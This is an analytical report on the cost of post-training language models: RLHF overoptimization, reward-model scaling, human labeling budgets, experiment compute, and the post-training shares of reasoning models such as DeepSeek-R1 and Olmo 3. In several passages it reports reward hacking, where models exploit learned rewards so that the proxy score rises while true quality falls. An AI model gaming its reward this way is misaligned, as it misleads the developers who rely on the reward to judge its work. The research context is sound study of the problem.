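The overoptimization experiments are the most direct evidence on why developers stopped. They show true quality levelling off or falling as training continues, with everything else held fixed. If training had merely drawn out all the model's abilities, quality should have levelled off without falling. The decline under human judges in 2020 and under the gold model in 2022 must therefore involve some fault in the reward. The plateau Hou and colleagues found in mathematics and coding is more ambiguous, since it could come from the reward model, the training algorithm, or a lack of further ability to draw out.

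The latent ability that models already had from pretraining better explains why so little post-training was enough to make a useful product. The first few hundred or thousand examples brought most of the visible change, so developers had much less to gain from another round. This explanation also fits the finding that larger language models gained less from RLHF, since they were better to begin with.

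Longer answers use more compute but don't change when the gains end. Suppose reinforcement learning stops helping after 256,000 answers, as it did in InstructGPT's small-model experiment. At 500 tokens per answer, prompt included, and 20N FLOP per token, the run is equivalent to pretraining on 0.43 billion tokens, or 0.14 percent of GPT-3's 300 billion. At 10,000 tokens per answer, it would be equivalent to 8.5 billion tokens, or 2.8 percent. But 8.5 billion is only 0.05 percent of the 15.6 trillion tokens in Llama 3.1's pretraining. To reach a similar share, a modern model would need far more answers as well as longer ones, and a reward that stays reliable throughout the longer run.

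The hardest explanation to rule out is that developers didn't try more preference training. As late as the end of 2024, Hou and colleagues wrote that researchers had paid little attention to how RLHF scales. No public experiment of the period trained a model of GPT-4's size against an equally large reward model until the gains ran out. But OpenAI researchers deliberately trained past the peak in 2020 and 2022, and Gao and colleagues mention in a footnote that one of their results contradicts other internal findings, so OpenAI had done more work on this than it published. Developers also increased reinforcement learning quickly once they used rewards that a program could check, which suggests that they had been willing to use more compute but had lacked a reward signal that justified it.

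### Whether better reward models move the limit

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that earlier reward models determined the point where more preference training stopped helping, but they don't suggest that a learned reward can be optimized indefinitely.

Many newer reward models write out a verdict, sometimes after some reasoning, whereas older ones output only a number. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested these generative models as judges of creative writing, with a 32-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. They trained language models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with an online form of DPO, in which the model keeps writing new pairs of answers and the judge picks the better answer in each pair.

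Larger judges produced better writers, even when the judge was larger than the writer. Increasing the judge's size from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters raised the gold model's rating of a 4-billion-parameter writer by 163 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 72 percent of direct comparisons. These judges gave a verdict without reasoning first, and the gains from size were less regular for judges that did reason first.

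More accurate judges didn't always train better writers. Judges that reasoned before deciding agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered directly, but they trained a worse writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. One reasoning judge was more useful partway through its own training, at 79.2 percent accuracy, than later, at 82.3 percent. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the reasoning itself may not explain the worse results. But a developer can't tell from accuracy on a fixed test how much optimization a reward model will withstand.

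Overoptimization also persisted. One writer trained with a reasoning judge peaked at 803 Elo points and had fallen to 501 by step 460. With the best judges, ratings were still at or near their highest at the end of the recorded run, but that run was short. Its 460 steps of 192 prompts, with two answers each, make about 177,000 answers, fewer than InstructGPT's 256,000. Highly rated models could also lose variety. In one setting, 94 percent of the best model's stories began with the same line. When a different large model compared a sample of stories from writers trained with the two kinds of judge, it preferred those from the direct-judge writers 42 times out of 80, too narrow a margin to confirm the gold model's ranking.

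Results for images and video are similarly mixed. *RewardDance* (2025) found that image generators improved with larger reward models, and that the larger generator improved more. Hou and colleagues found that larger language models improved less, though they held the reward model fixed as the language model grew. *SoliReward* (2025), on video, found large gains from increasing the reward model from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, but little further gain at 14 billion, perhaps because there wasn't enough data to train the largest model.

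Giving generative judges more compute can also improve the training signal without new human labels. *RRC* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning keeps improving as the judge does more computation for each verdict. This would increase the compute needed for post-training. Updating a model with PPO on a 500-token answer takes about 10,000N FLOP, at 20N per token. A judge of the same size adds 2,000N if it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning once. If it does this 16 times and the verdict is decided by majority vote, it adds 32,000N, more than three times the compute for everything else.

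Another approach gets more information from existing human feedback. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary comparisons leave reward models open to exploitation because they don't record why a person preferred an answer, so a reward model may learn to favor length or agreement with the user. Programs that check answers avoid this but cover few tasks, and they sometimes reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". Wang and colleagues extracted yes-or-no criteria, such as whether code is readable, from people's written comments. Reward models trained on these criteria outperformed conventional ones trained on a similar amount of data. But the comparison used benchmarks for reward models, and Raychev and colleagues found that doing well on such benchmarks doesn't guarantee that training will keep helping for longer.

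The number of human comparisons may be the more stubborn limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on how much true reward any method can gain from M comparisons while staying within a KL divergence of K:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true reward among possible answers, and p is the fraction of those answers relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1 and no limit on K, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by 9 percent, from 4.9σ to 5.4σ. The useful amount of divergence also grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a much larger data set makes only slightly more optimization useful.

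The proof assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside the data set. Real reward models generalize to new answers, so the ceiling isn't a strict limit on RLHF. But Aouad and colleagues found the same flattening in practice. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. When the labels contained no noise, the square root of log M explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the largest achievable gain. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, while a straight line explained only about half. They tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of existing answers but not reinforcement learning, which Gao and colleagues had found to need much more KL divergence for the same gain.

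## What post-training cost in data, staff and trial runs

The one percent figure excludes spending on data, staff and trial runs. Better reward models needed more human comparisons, which were expensive. Developers also paid teams to design the training and ran many experiments before the final runs.

### Estimates of the whole bill

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) who worked on Tülu 3, published rough estimates of the full cost of post-training Meta's models in *The state of post-training in 2025*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects.

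| Model | Date | Estimated cost | What Lambert lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Early 2023 | Far below $1 million | Instruction tuning only |
| Llama 2 | Mid-2023 | $10–20 million | 1.4 million comparisons, fine-tuning, RLHF, safety work |
| Llama 3.1 | Mid-2024 | Over $50 million | Similar preference data, a team of about 200, larger models |

Lambert calls these figures guesses, based mainly on headcount and data, with compute pushing the totals higher. He puts a human comparison at $5 to $20, so 1.4 million comparisons would cost $7 million to $28 million. His estimate for Llama 2 falls within that range, but he may well have calculated it this way, so the agreement does little to confirm the estimate.

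Staff costs alone could account for Llama 3.1's $50 million. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic lose billions on AI development and operations*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI had about 1,500 employees in 2024 and staff costs of up to $1.5 billion, or about $1 million per employee. At that rate, a team of 200 would cost $50 million in three months, or in six months at half the rate.

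Lambert also writes that post-training was still far cheaper than pretraining. That is hard to reconcile with his figures if pretraining means only the final run. If GPUs ran at 40 percent of a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and cost $2 an hour each, Llama 3.1's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have cost about $53 million, close to his minimum for post-training. He may have counted pretraining's staff and experiments too.

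Post-training cost much less without human labels. The Tülu 3 team had only 10 to 15 people, according to *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training*, The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with Lambert. The team bought no human data, but Lambert still estimates that the project cost more than $1 million.

### Llama 2's comparisons at ten dollars each

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons of its own for Llama 2, each with two texts of about 800 tokens. One pass over them is 2.3 billion tokens, or 0.11 percent of the two trillion used in pretraining. If a 70-billion-parameter reward model processed them as efficiently as the main model processed its pretraining text, it would need about 1,950 GPU-hours, or 0.11 percent of the 1,720,320 used to pretrain the main model.

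The Decoder reports that OpenAI rented Nvidia A100 processors, the kind Meta used, at a discounted $1.30 an hour. Meta may have paid a different price, but even doubling it would not change the comparison much.

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons at $5 each | 1.42 million | $7.1 million |
| Comparisons at $10 each | 1.42 million | $14.2 million |
| Comparisons at $20 each | 1.42 million | $28.4 million |
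| Pretraining the 70-billion-parameter model | 1,720,000 GPU-hours | $2.2 million |
| Training one reward model on the comparisons | 1,950 GPU-hours | $2,500 |
| Post-training at 0.5% of pretraining, the upper limit without rejection sampling | 8,600 GPU-hours | $11,000 |

At $10 each, the comparisons cost more than five thousand times as much as the compute to train a reward model on them, and about six times as much as the compute to pretrain the largest model. All the final post-training runs would have cost less than $100,000, even if rejection sampling had brought post-training up to one percent of pretraining compute and the processors had run at a quarter of their pretraining efficiency.

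The price per comparison is the least certain number here, because it comes from Lambert's general range and not from what Meta paid. However, the labels would have cost more than training the reward model at any price above about a fifth of a cent per comparison.

InstructGPT's human feedback probably also cost more than its compute, even though mixing in pretraining data made the compute unusually large. Its 60 petaflop/s-days would have taken about 38,000 hours on V100 processors at 30 percent of peak speed, and OpenAI used about 20,000 hours of human feedback. The compute would have cost at least as much as the feedback only if an hour of a person's work, including the contracting firm's fee, cost no more than about two hours of V100 time.

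### Why the label budget set the limit

At $10 per comparison, doubling Meta's preference data would have cost another $14 million, while two thousand processors could have trained the reward model on the new comparisons in about an hour. More labels would probably have helped, since Meta's reward models were still becoming more accurate as the data grew. Spare processors were much less useful without new labels, because reward models overfitted when they trained repeatedly on the same comparisons.

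Developers couldn't easily stockpile labels either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that comparisons work best when the answers come from a recent version of the model being trained. Meta therefore collected labels in weekly batches as the model changed.

Lambert also writes that a typical contract for this data delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and a small one costs about $500,000. The developer and the labeling company use the first weeks to settle the instructions, and the developer usually has to throw out more of the data from those weeks than from later ones. If all goes well, the model visibly improves by the fourth or fifth week. Labeling companies have a limited supply of workers and tend to favor large or well-known customers. Developers have to book weeks ahead for popular subjects such as mathematics and coding. Lambert thinks developers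 probably spend millions of dollars on data that never reaches a final model.

At $10 per comparison, the $500,000 contract buys 50,000 comparisons, delivered over six weeks. If they are as long as Llama 2's, a 70-billion-parameter reward model can process them all in about 70 GPU-hours, or just over an hour on 64 GPUs.

The limit loosened when models became good enough to judge answers themselves. Lambert puts AI feedback at less than a cent per comparison, or under $14,000 for as many comparisons as Meta collected. In his experience it became usable only with models of GPT-4's quality, which was too late for InstructGPT and the first ChatGPT. He says that academic studies have found AI preference data about as good as human data, but that the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

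### Labeling revenue and compute in 2024

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang made a similar comparison for the whole industry. They added up 2024 revenue estimates for the main data-labeling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. They compared this with the total compute cost of leading models released that year, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. The labeling total was about 3.1 times the compute total. The compute figures are marginal costs, which cover the final training runs but not earlier research or data center construction.

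Those runs include pretraining. If post-training took one percent of the compute, then by the same figures labeling would cost about 300 times as much as post-training compute.

The main problem is that the labeling companies' revenue covers much more than these models. Fortune (2024) describes annotators marking pedestrians and traffic lights in camera images, and companies paying to label customer information and other private data for their own AI systems. Other developers buy labels too, and Zhu and Kang don't name any of Google's models. If just under a third of the revenue came from the models they counted, labeling and compute would have cost the same. Their method also misses some spending, such as pay for labelers whom developers employ directly, but this is probably less than the unrelated revenue it includes.

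Zhu and Kang also report that labeling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute much of the growth to Mercor, whose annualized revenue rose unusually fast from $1 million to $100 million, and they don't expect such rates to continue. The 88-fold figure is hard to believe as a ratio of total revenues. They quote a Bloomberg report that Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024. If the industry total that year was between $1 billion and $2 billion, an 88-fold rise would mean that all these companies together took in only $11 million to $23 million in 2023.

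Their case study of MiniMax-M1, a later reasoning model, depends just as heavily on an assumed price. They value its roughly 140,000 reinforcement learning samples at $100 each, or $14 million, compared with $500,000 for compute. MiniMax didn't disclose what it paid. The two costs would be equal at $3.57 per sample, and a developer that reuses problems with known answers may pay less.

So the 3.1 figure is useful mainly as a sign that labeling was a large expense. The Llama 2 calculation is better evidence about a particular model, because the number of comparisons is known and only the price is uncertain.

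### How much compute went to experiments

Zhu and Kang's total for labeling revenue also includes data that developers bought for experiments or later discarded, whereas their compute total covers only the runs that produced released models.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Epoch AI, 2026), Denain and Wu estimated how much this leaves out. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each company's final runs from its released models, and added an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

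| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The error margins are wide. Denain and Wu could only place the training cost of MiniMax's Hailuo video models between $5 million and $51 million, and without those models MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent. Epoch AI relied for OpenAI on press reports of investor documents that included projections for the last months of 2024. It counted $3 billion of training costs as compute, but The Decoder describes a $3 billion training budget that includes payments for data, so some of the $5 billion may not be compute.

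Even so, experiments and other research probably cost several times as much as the final runs. If the developers in Zhu and Kang's comparison all resembled OpenAI, counting all their research compute would lower the ratio of label costs to compute costs from 3.1 to about 0.3. Labels would still have cost far more than the compute for the final post-training runs.

Denain and Wu don't separate pretraining experiments from post-training experiments. Lambert writes in his textbook that developing a post-training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the final few runs. For a new pretrained model, he recommends trying ten learning rates over a wide range, then more in a narrower range, and repeating the best settings with different random seeds. If the first ten trials are full length, they alone use ten times the compute of one final run.

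Experiments on small models can raise the total. The Tülu 3 team ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations on models of about 7 billion parameters. A thousand complete training runs at that size would take about as much compute as 100 runs of the same length at 70 billion parameters, or 17 at 405 billion. Many of these experiments were surely shorter than a complete run, and evaluations involve no training.

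However, the 10-to-100 range is one practitioner's estimate and may be too high for the earliest assistants. The learning-rate trials that OpenAI listed for InstructGPT used only about two and a half times as much compute as the final run.

### Measurements from Olmo 3

Ai2 later measured this directly for Olmo 3, its 2025 family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) divides the GPU-hours into final runs and development. The last column shows the total as a multiple of the final runs.

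| Stage | Final runs (GPU-hours) | All runs (GPU-hours) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,284,762 | 4,074,452 | 3.2 |
| Midtraining and data mixing | 62,183 | 2,481,054 | 40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,293 | 299,635 | 14 |
| DPO | 1,947 | 67,269 | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,142 | 1,412,630 | 12 |
| All post-training | 138,382 | 1,779,534 | 13 |

Post-training has the larger multiple because a full-size trial takes relatively little compute. For one stage of fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model, the team tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. It merged two of the resulting models, and Morrison and colleagues count those two runs as final. The four runs together took about 37,000 GPU-hours, while a single extra pretraining run at that size would have taken more than a million.

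Half of the Olmo 3 models are reasoning models, so post-training took a larger share of compute than in earlier assistants. The final post-training runs used 11 percent as many GPU-hours as the final pretraining runs. That figure rises to 139 percent if experiments are counted for post-training only, and to 44 percent if they are counted for both.

These hours exclude another 4.9 million on a different kind of processor, which the team used to generate and filter post-training data. Generating the data by machine saved Ai2 from paying people to write it, but Morrison and colleagues estimate that generating and filtering it emitted 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 647 tonnes for all the final runs, including pretraining.

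### The one percent figure with experiments included

Let *a* be the ratio of all post-training compute to the compute used in the final post-training runs, and let *b* be the same ratio for pretraining. A share of one percent becomes *a* percent if experiments are counted only for post-training, and *a*/*b* percent if they are counted for pretraining too. If post-training experiments take 10 to 100 times the compute of the final runs, *a* is 11 to 101, because the total includes the final runs.

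The table combines Lambert's range with two values for the pretraining ratio. One is the median of 2.2 from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, which covers whole projects but should be close to the pretraining ratio when post-training is small. The other comes from assuming that OpenAI's final runs used 9.6 percent of its research compute and that the rest went to experiments in pretraining or post-training.

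| Assumption | a | b | Experiments in the numerator only | Experiments on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs only | 1 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Lambert's low end, median project | 11 | 2.2 | 11% | 5% |
| Lambert's high end, median project | 101 | 2.2 | 101% | 46% |
| Olmo 3's multiples | 13 | 3.2 | 13% | 4% |
| Lambert's low end, OpenAI's spending | 11 | 10.4 | 11% | 1.1% |
| Lambert's high end, OpenAI's spending | 101 | 9.5 | 101% | 11% |

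The numerator-only column exaggerates post-training's importance because it compares years of post-training research with a single pretraining run. Counting research on both sides is fairer, and a result between one and five percent seems most plausible for the assistants of 2022 to 2024. The 46 percent figure requires the top of Lambert's range and little experimentation in pretraining. The OpenAI rows are also uncertain because the company's 2024 spending included video and reasoning models, and the calculation treats dollars as if they were operations. For Olmo 3, counting midtraining as part of pretraining would lower the last figure from 4 to 2.6 percent.

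Experiments for a model like Llama 2 would still have cost less than human labels. If Meta had spent a hundred times the compute of the final runs on developing the recipe, the $11,000 compute cost in the earlier table would rise to about $1.1 million, less than a tenth of the price of the comparisons at $10 each. For Llama 3.1, the same multiple could have been far more expensive. One percent of its pretraining compute cost about $530,000, and adding a hundred times as much for experiments brings the total to about $53 million, roughly Lambert's minimum for the entire post-training effort.

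## Published post-training shares of reasoning models, 2024 to 2026

Human labeling had limited post-training compute, and reasoning models loosened that limit. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer, so a model can learn from millions of attempts without anyone comparing them. Developers began sampling many attempts at each problem and letting each one run to thousands of tokens. The published post-training shares for these models range from under 0.01 percent of pretraining compute to more than 10 percent, partly because developers count different things.

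### Rewards from a checking program

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3 by reinforcement learning alone, with no supervised fine-tuning first. The model earned one reward when a program verified its code or its mathematical answers, which had to be in a set format, such as inside a box. It earned a second reward, of equal weight, for putting its reasoning between the required markers. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its answers became much longer.

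DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these problems because it had seen models exploit such rewards in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining a reward model takes a lot of compute. It still used learned rewards for general requests such as writing. In one experiment, the learned reward kept rising while the model's results on competitive programming problems fell, a problem that Gao and colleagues had measured in 2022. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final reinforcement learning stage, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

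Checkable problems also need preparation. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on the company's first in-house reasoning model, describes a set of more than five million science and mathematics problems. The team rewrote most multiple-choice questions as open ones, because a model can earn the reward on a multiple-choice question by guessing. It also had models of four ability levels attempt each problem several times. When the strongest model rarely reached the official answer, a judge model compared the official answer with the strongest model's most common answer. The team dropped the problem if the judge chose the strongest model's answer.

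Both companies trained with versions of GRPO, which compares each answer with the other answers to the same problem. If answer i earns reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, there is no difference to learn from and the compute for generating them is wasted.

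Hard problems therefore need many attempts. If a model solves a problem one time in 20, 4 attempts include at least one success 19 percent of the time, 16 attempts do 56 percent of the time, and 128 attempts almost always do. DeepSeek used 16 attempts and Microsoft AI used 128. To save compute, Microsoft AI generated 16 attempts first and dropped the problem unless between 5 and 80 percent of them succeeded. After all 128, it kept the group only if between 10 and 80 percent had succeeded.

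Developers can now use far more compute on each problem than they could on a human comparison. One of Meta's comparisons for Llama 2 gave a reward model about 1,600 tokens to train on. A model that makes 128 attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, generates 1.28 million tokens, and the developer can reuse the problem later.

### One training step, counted in tokens

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on 256,000 answers in 500 batches of 512. R1-Zero also trained on 512 answers per step, 16 for each of 32 questions. MAI-Thinking-1 could train on up to 12,000 answers per step.

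The table assumes that InstructGPT's answers averaged 200 tokens, plus 166 for the prompt, and that the reasoning models' answers averaged 10,000. The 10,000 figure is probably too high for R1-Zero. Its early answers were much shorter, and the mathematics and programming examples that DeepSeek later collected for R1 averaged about 6,100 and 7,400 tokens.

| | InstructGPT | R1-Zero | MAI-Thinking-1 |
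|---|---|---|---|
| Answers per step | 512 | 512 | Up to 12,000 |
| Tokens per answer (assumed) | 366 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Tokens per step | 187,000 | 5.1 million | Up to 120 million |
| FLOP per token | 10.3N | 10N | 8N |
| Equivalent pretraining tokens | 0.3 million | 8.5 million | Up to 160 million |

The compute per token hardly changed. Relative to model size, a training step for R1-Zero takes about 26 times as much compute as one for InstructGPT because the answers are longer. A step for MAI-Thinking-1 takes up to 500 times as much because the batches are also larger.

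The comparison looks very different with InstructGPT's pretraining mix included. At full length, the mix adds 8.4 million tokens to each step. That brings InstructGPT's step to 8.7 million equivalent tokens, slightly more than R1-Zero's. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps instead of 500, but DeepSeek-V3's pretraining set was also 49 times as large as GPT-3's. On these assumptions, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 0.6 percent as many operations as pretraining, less than InstructGPT's 1.65 percent. Its answers would have had to average about 27,500 tokens to match InstructGPT's share. (Attention, which this calculation leaves out, would lower that length somewhat.)

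So R1-Zero's post-training share, measured in operations, probably didn't exceed the share OpenAI had disclosed three years earlier. But the compute used for learning from rewards had grown about tenfold relative to pretraining, from roughly 0.05 percent of pretraining compute to 0.6 percent.

### DeepSeek-R1's hours and the earlier estimate

An expanded version of the paper later disclosed how many processor hours R1 took. The last column shows those hours divided by the 2,664,000 that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists for pretraining.

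| Part of the work | GPU-hours (Nvidia H800) | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 3.8% |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 | 41,000 | 1.5% |
| Total | 147,000 | 5.5% |

Before this disclosure, the best public estimate was much higher. In a 2025 newsletter on how far reasoning training could grow, Epoch AI cited Ege Erdil's estimate that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 20 percent of pretraining compute. He assumed that the model generated around two trillion tokens, and put the cost at about $1 million.

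The published settings rule out two trillion tokens. R1-Zero's answers were limited to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 for the remaining 2,200. If every answer had reached the limit, the model would have written 211 billion tokens. If R1's own training produced tokens at the same rate per hour, the two models together would have written fewer than 300 billion. With answers of 10,000 tokens, R1-Zero would have written 53 billion.

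Erdil's estimate was closer in cost, at $1 million against the $294,000 that DeepSeek calculates at $2 per GPU-hour, because two errors partly cancelled. The estimate assumed far too many tokens, but it also implied much less GPU time per token than R1-Zero's training actually took. At $2 an hour, $1 million pays for 500,000 GPU-hours, and performing 6 × 10²³ FLOP in that time requires about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second from each GPU. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining ran at almost exactly that speed, but if R1-Zero's answers averaged 10,000 tokens, its GPUs ran at only about a sixth of it.

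This difference in speed also explains how R1-Zero's share can be 3.8 percent in GPU-hours and perhaps 0.6 percent in operations.

R1's share also depends on whether it includes R1-Zero's training. DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3's pretrained weights rather than from R1-Zero. It fine-tuned those weights on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and ran reinforcement learning on the result. It then used that model to write about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added 200,000 examples of other kinds, fine-tuned the pretrained weights on all of them, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Nathan Lambert describes R1-Zero in his notes as a way to seed reasoning behavior for the full run.

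R1's post-training share is 1.5 percent if only the final model's own training counts, and 5.5 percent if R1-Zero and the data creation are included. The higher figure seems fairer because R1's recipe depended on what R1-Zero had learned. Neither figure includes the preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran with a 30-billion-parameter model on older processors.

### How distillation makes the share tiny

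Epoch AI also estimated the shares of two other reasoning models from 2025. Reinforcement learning for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which has 253 billion parameters, took 140,000 H100 GPU-hours, or about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP if the processors ran at 30 percent of their peak speed. Nvidia built the model from Llama 3.1 405B, whose pretraining took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the share is about 0.4 percent.

Nvidia used more processor time than DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, but this was a far smaller share of pretraining compute. That is mostly because Nvidia started from Llama 3.1 405B, which took more than ten times as much compute to pretrain as DeepSeek-V3.

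Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, with 14 billion parameters, had a much shorter run of 90 steps. Each step again used 512 answers, eight for each of 64 problems. Epoch AI estimated from a graph that the answers averaged about 10,000 tokens, which gives 460 million tokens in all. At 6N FLOP per token, the run took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or less than 0.01 percent of pretraining. Including generation raises the total by a third, to about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

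Both models score well on reasoning tests. Before reinforcement learning, Nvidia fine-tuned its model on data from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft fine-tuned its model on data from OpenAI's o3-mini. This data included many examples of long, successful reasoning. The estimates of 0.4 percent and under 0.01 percent cover only the reinforcement learning, so they exclude the compute used for fine-tuning and for the reasoning models that produced the data.

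DeepSeek's distillation gives an idea of how much compute a teacher model can save. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on the 800,000 examples it had collected for R1, without reinforcement learning. The resulting models reasoned better than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The examples average 5,355 tokens, so three passes come to 13 billion tokens, or 0.09 percent of the pretraining tokens for a model pretrained on 15 trillion.

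If the GPUs ran as fast as they did in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, training an 8-billion-parameter student for three passes over its data would take about 500 GPU-hours. Producing the teacher took 147,000 GPU-hours, not counting its pretraining. The student needs far less compute because it trains only on finished solutions that have already been checked. R1-Zero had to generate about 5.3 million attempts, many of them wrong, and learned from a single reward for each.

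A strong reasoning model with a tiny post-training share is weak evidence that reasoning takes little compute to learn, because another developer may have already spent the compute on that learning.

### Disclosures from late 2025 and 2026

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts the model's post-training budget at more than 10 percent of the pretraining cost. If "pretraining" means DeepSeek-V3's original run, that is at least 266,000 GPU-hours, compared with 5,000 for DeepSeek-V3's post-training a year earlier.

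This figure is less precise than the one for R1 because DeepSeek gives a ratio but not the hours behind it. DeepSeek applies the ratio to all post-training in one passage and only to reinforcement learning in another. It also trained the model on 944 billion more tokens of long texts to adapt it to a new attention method. DeepSeek calls this continued pretraining, but these tokens equal 6.4 percent of DeepSeek-V3's original pretraining set, so counting that stage as post-training would raise the share considerably.

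It is also unclear whether the 10 percent includes DeepSeek's specialist models. DeepSeek trained separate models for six areas, including mathematics, programming and web search, each with large-scale reinforcement learning. It then used these models to generate training data for the final model, which it trained with a further round of reinforcement learning on all the areas together.

Ai2's Olmo 3 has the best documented share, which Morrison and colleagues measured at 11 percent. Reinforcement learning accounted for 83 percent of the post-training hours. The post-training total covers several finished models built on the same pretrained ones, so a single model's share would be lower. *Olmo 3* mentions that testing intermediate versions took a larger part of the compute during post-training because reasoning models write long answers.

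Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, told Interconnects listeners that the model's simple recipe doesn't represent what the frontier companies do. He, Timbers and their colleagues added reasoning to Ai2's existing recipe instead of rebuilding it around reinforcement learning as DeepSeek had done.

MAI-Thinking-1 could be a more informative case, because Microsoft AI says it used no distillation from other companies' models. The model uses 35 billion parameters per token, and its main pretraining phase covered 30 trillion tokens, which required 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Microsoft reports that about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 processors ran at around 20 percent of a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. At that rate, pretraining took about 3.5 million GPU-hours.

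The largest reinforcement learning job used 4,096 processors to generate answers and 768 to update the model, but its duration is not reported. In about seven hours, a job of that size would use 1 percent as many processor-hours as pretraining did. It would reach 10 percent in three days and 100 percent in a month.

Token counts give a rough estimate of the compute. If each step had 12,000 answers, a thousand steps would take about 0.5 percent of pretraining compute if the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, and 2.7 percent if they averaged 50,000. The team trained three specialists and describes runs of thousands of steps, so a total of several percent seems likely, and more than 10 percent is possible. The average answer length is a guess. Microsoft first capped answers at 8,000 tokens and raised the cap in stages to 128,000.

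| Model | Date | Disclosed or estimated post-training | Share of pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | September 2024 (preview) | Missing | Missing | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 41,000 GPU-hours, or 147,000 with R1-Zero and data creation | 1.5% or 5.5% | Disclosed hours |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | April 2025 | 140,000 GPU-hours, reinforcement learning only | About 0.4% of operations | Epoch AI's estimate from disclosed hours |
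| Phi-4-reasoning | April 2025 | Under 10²⁰ FLOP, reinforcement learning only | Under 0.01% of operations | Epoch AI's estimate from settings |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Hours missing | Over 10% of cost | Company statement |
| Olmo 3, all versions | December 2025 | 138,000 GPU-hours | 11% | Measured hours |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | January 2026 | Missing | Missing | |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Missing | Missing | |
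| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Missing | Missing | |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | Missing | Missing | |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | Missing | Missing | |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | Up to 4,864 processors, duration missing | Missing; perhaps several percent of operations | Rough calculation from settings |

The Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 figures suggest that a share of around 10 percent was achievable by the end of 2025, though two developers are too few to establish a norm. The 2026 rows have a large gap, and older shares are a poor guide to that year because recipes changed again.

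### What counts as the final run

Earlier assistants usually had one line of training, so it was fairly clear which runs had produced the released model. Many 2026 models combine several lines. According to Interconnects, whose notes began as slides made with AI assistance, Xiaomi introduced this approach with MiMo-V2-Flash. It trained about six specialist models, then trained one general model to imitate them. DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra extended this to more than ten specialists.

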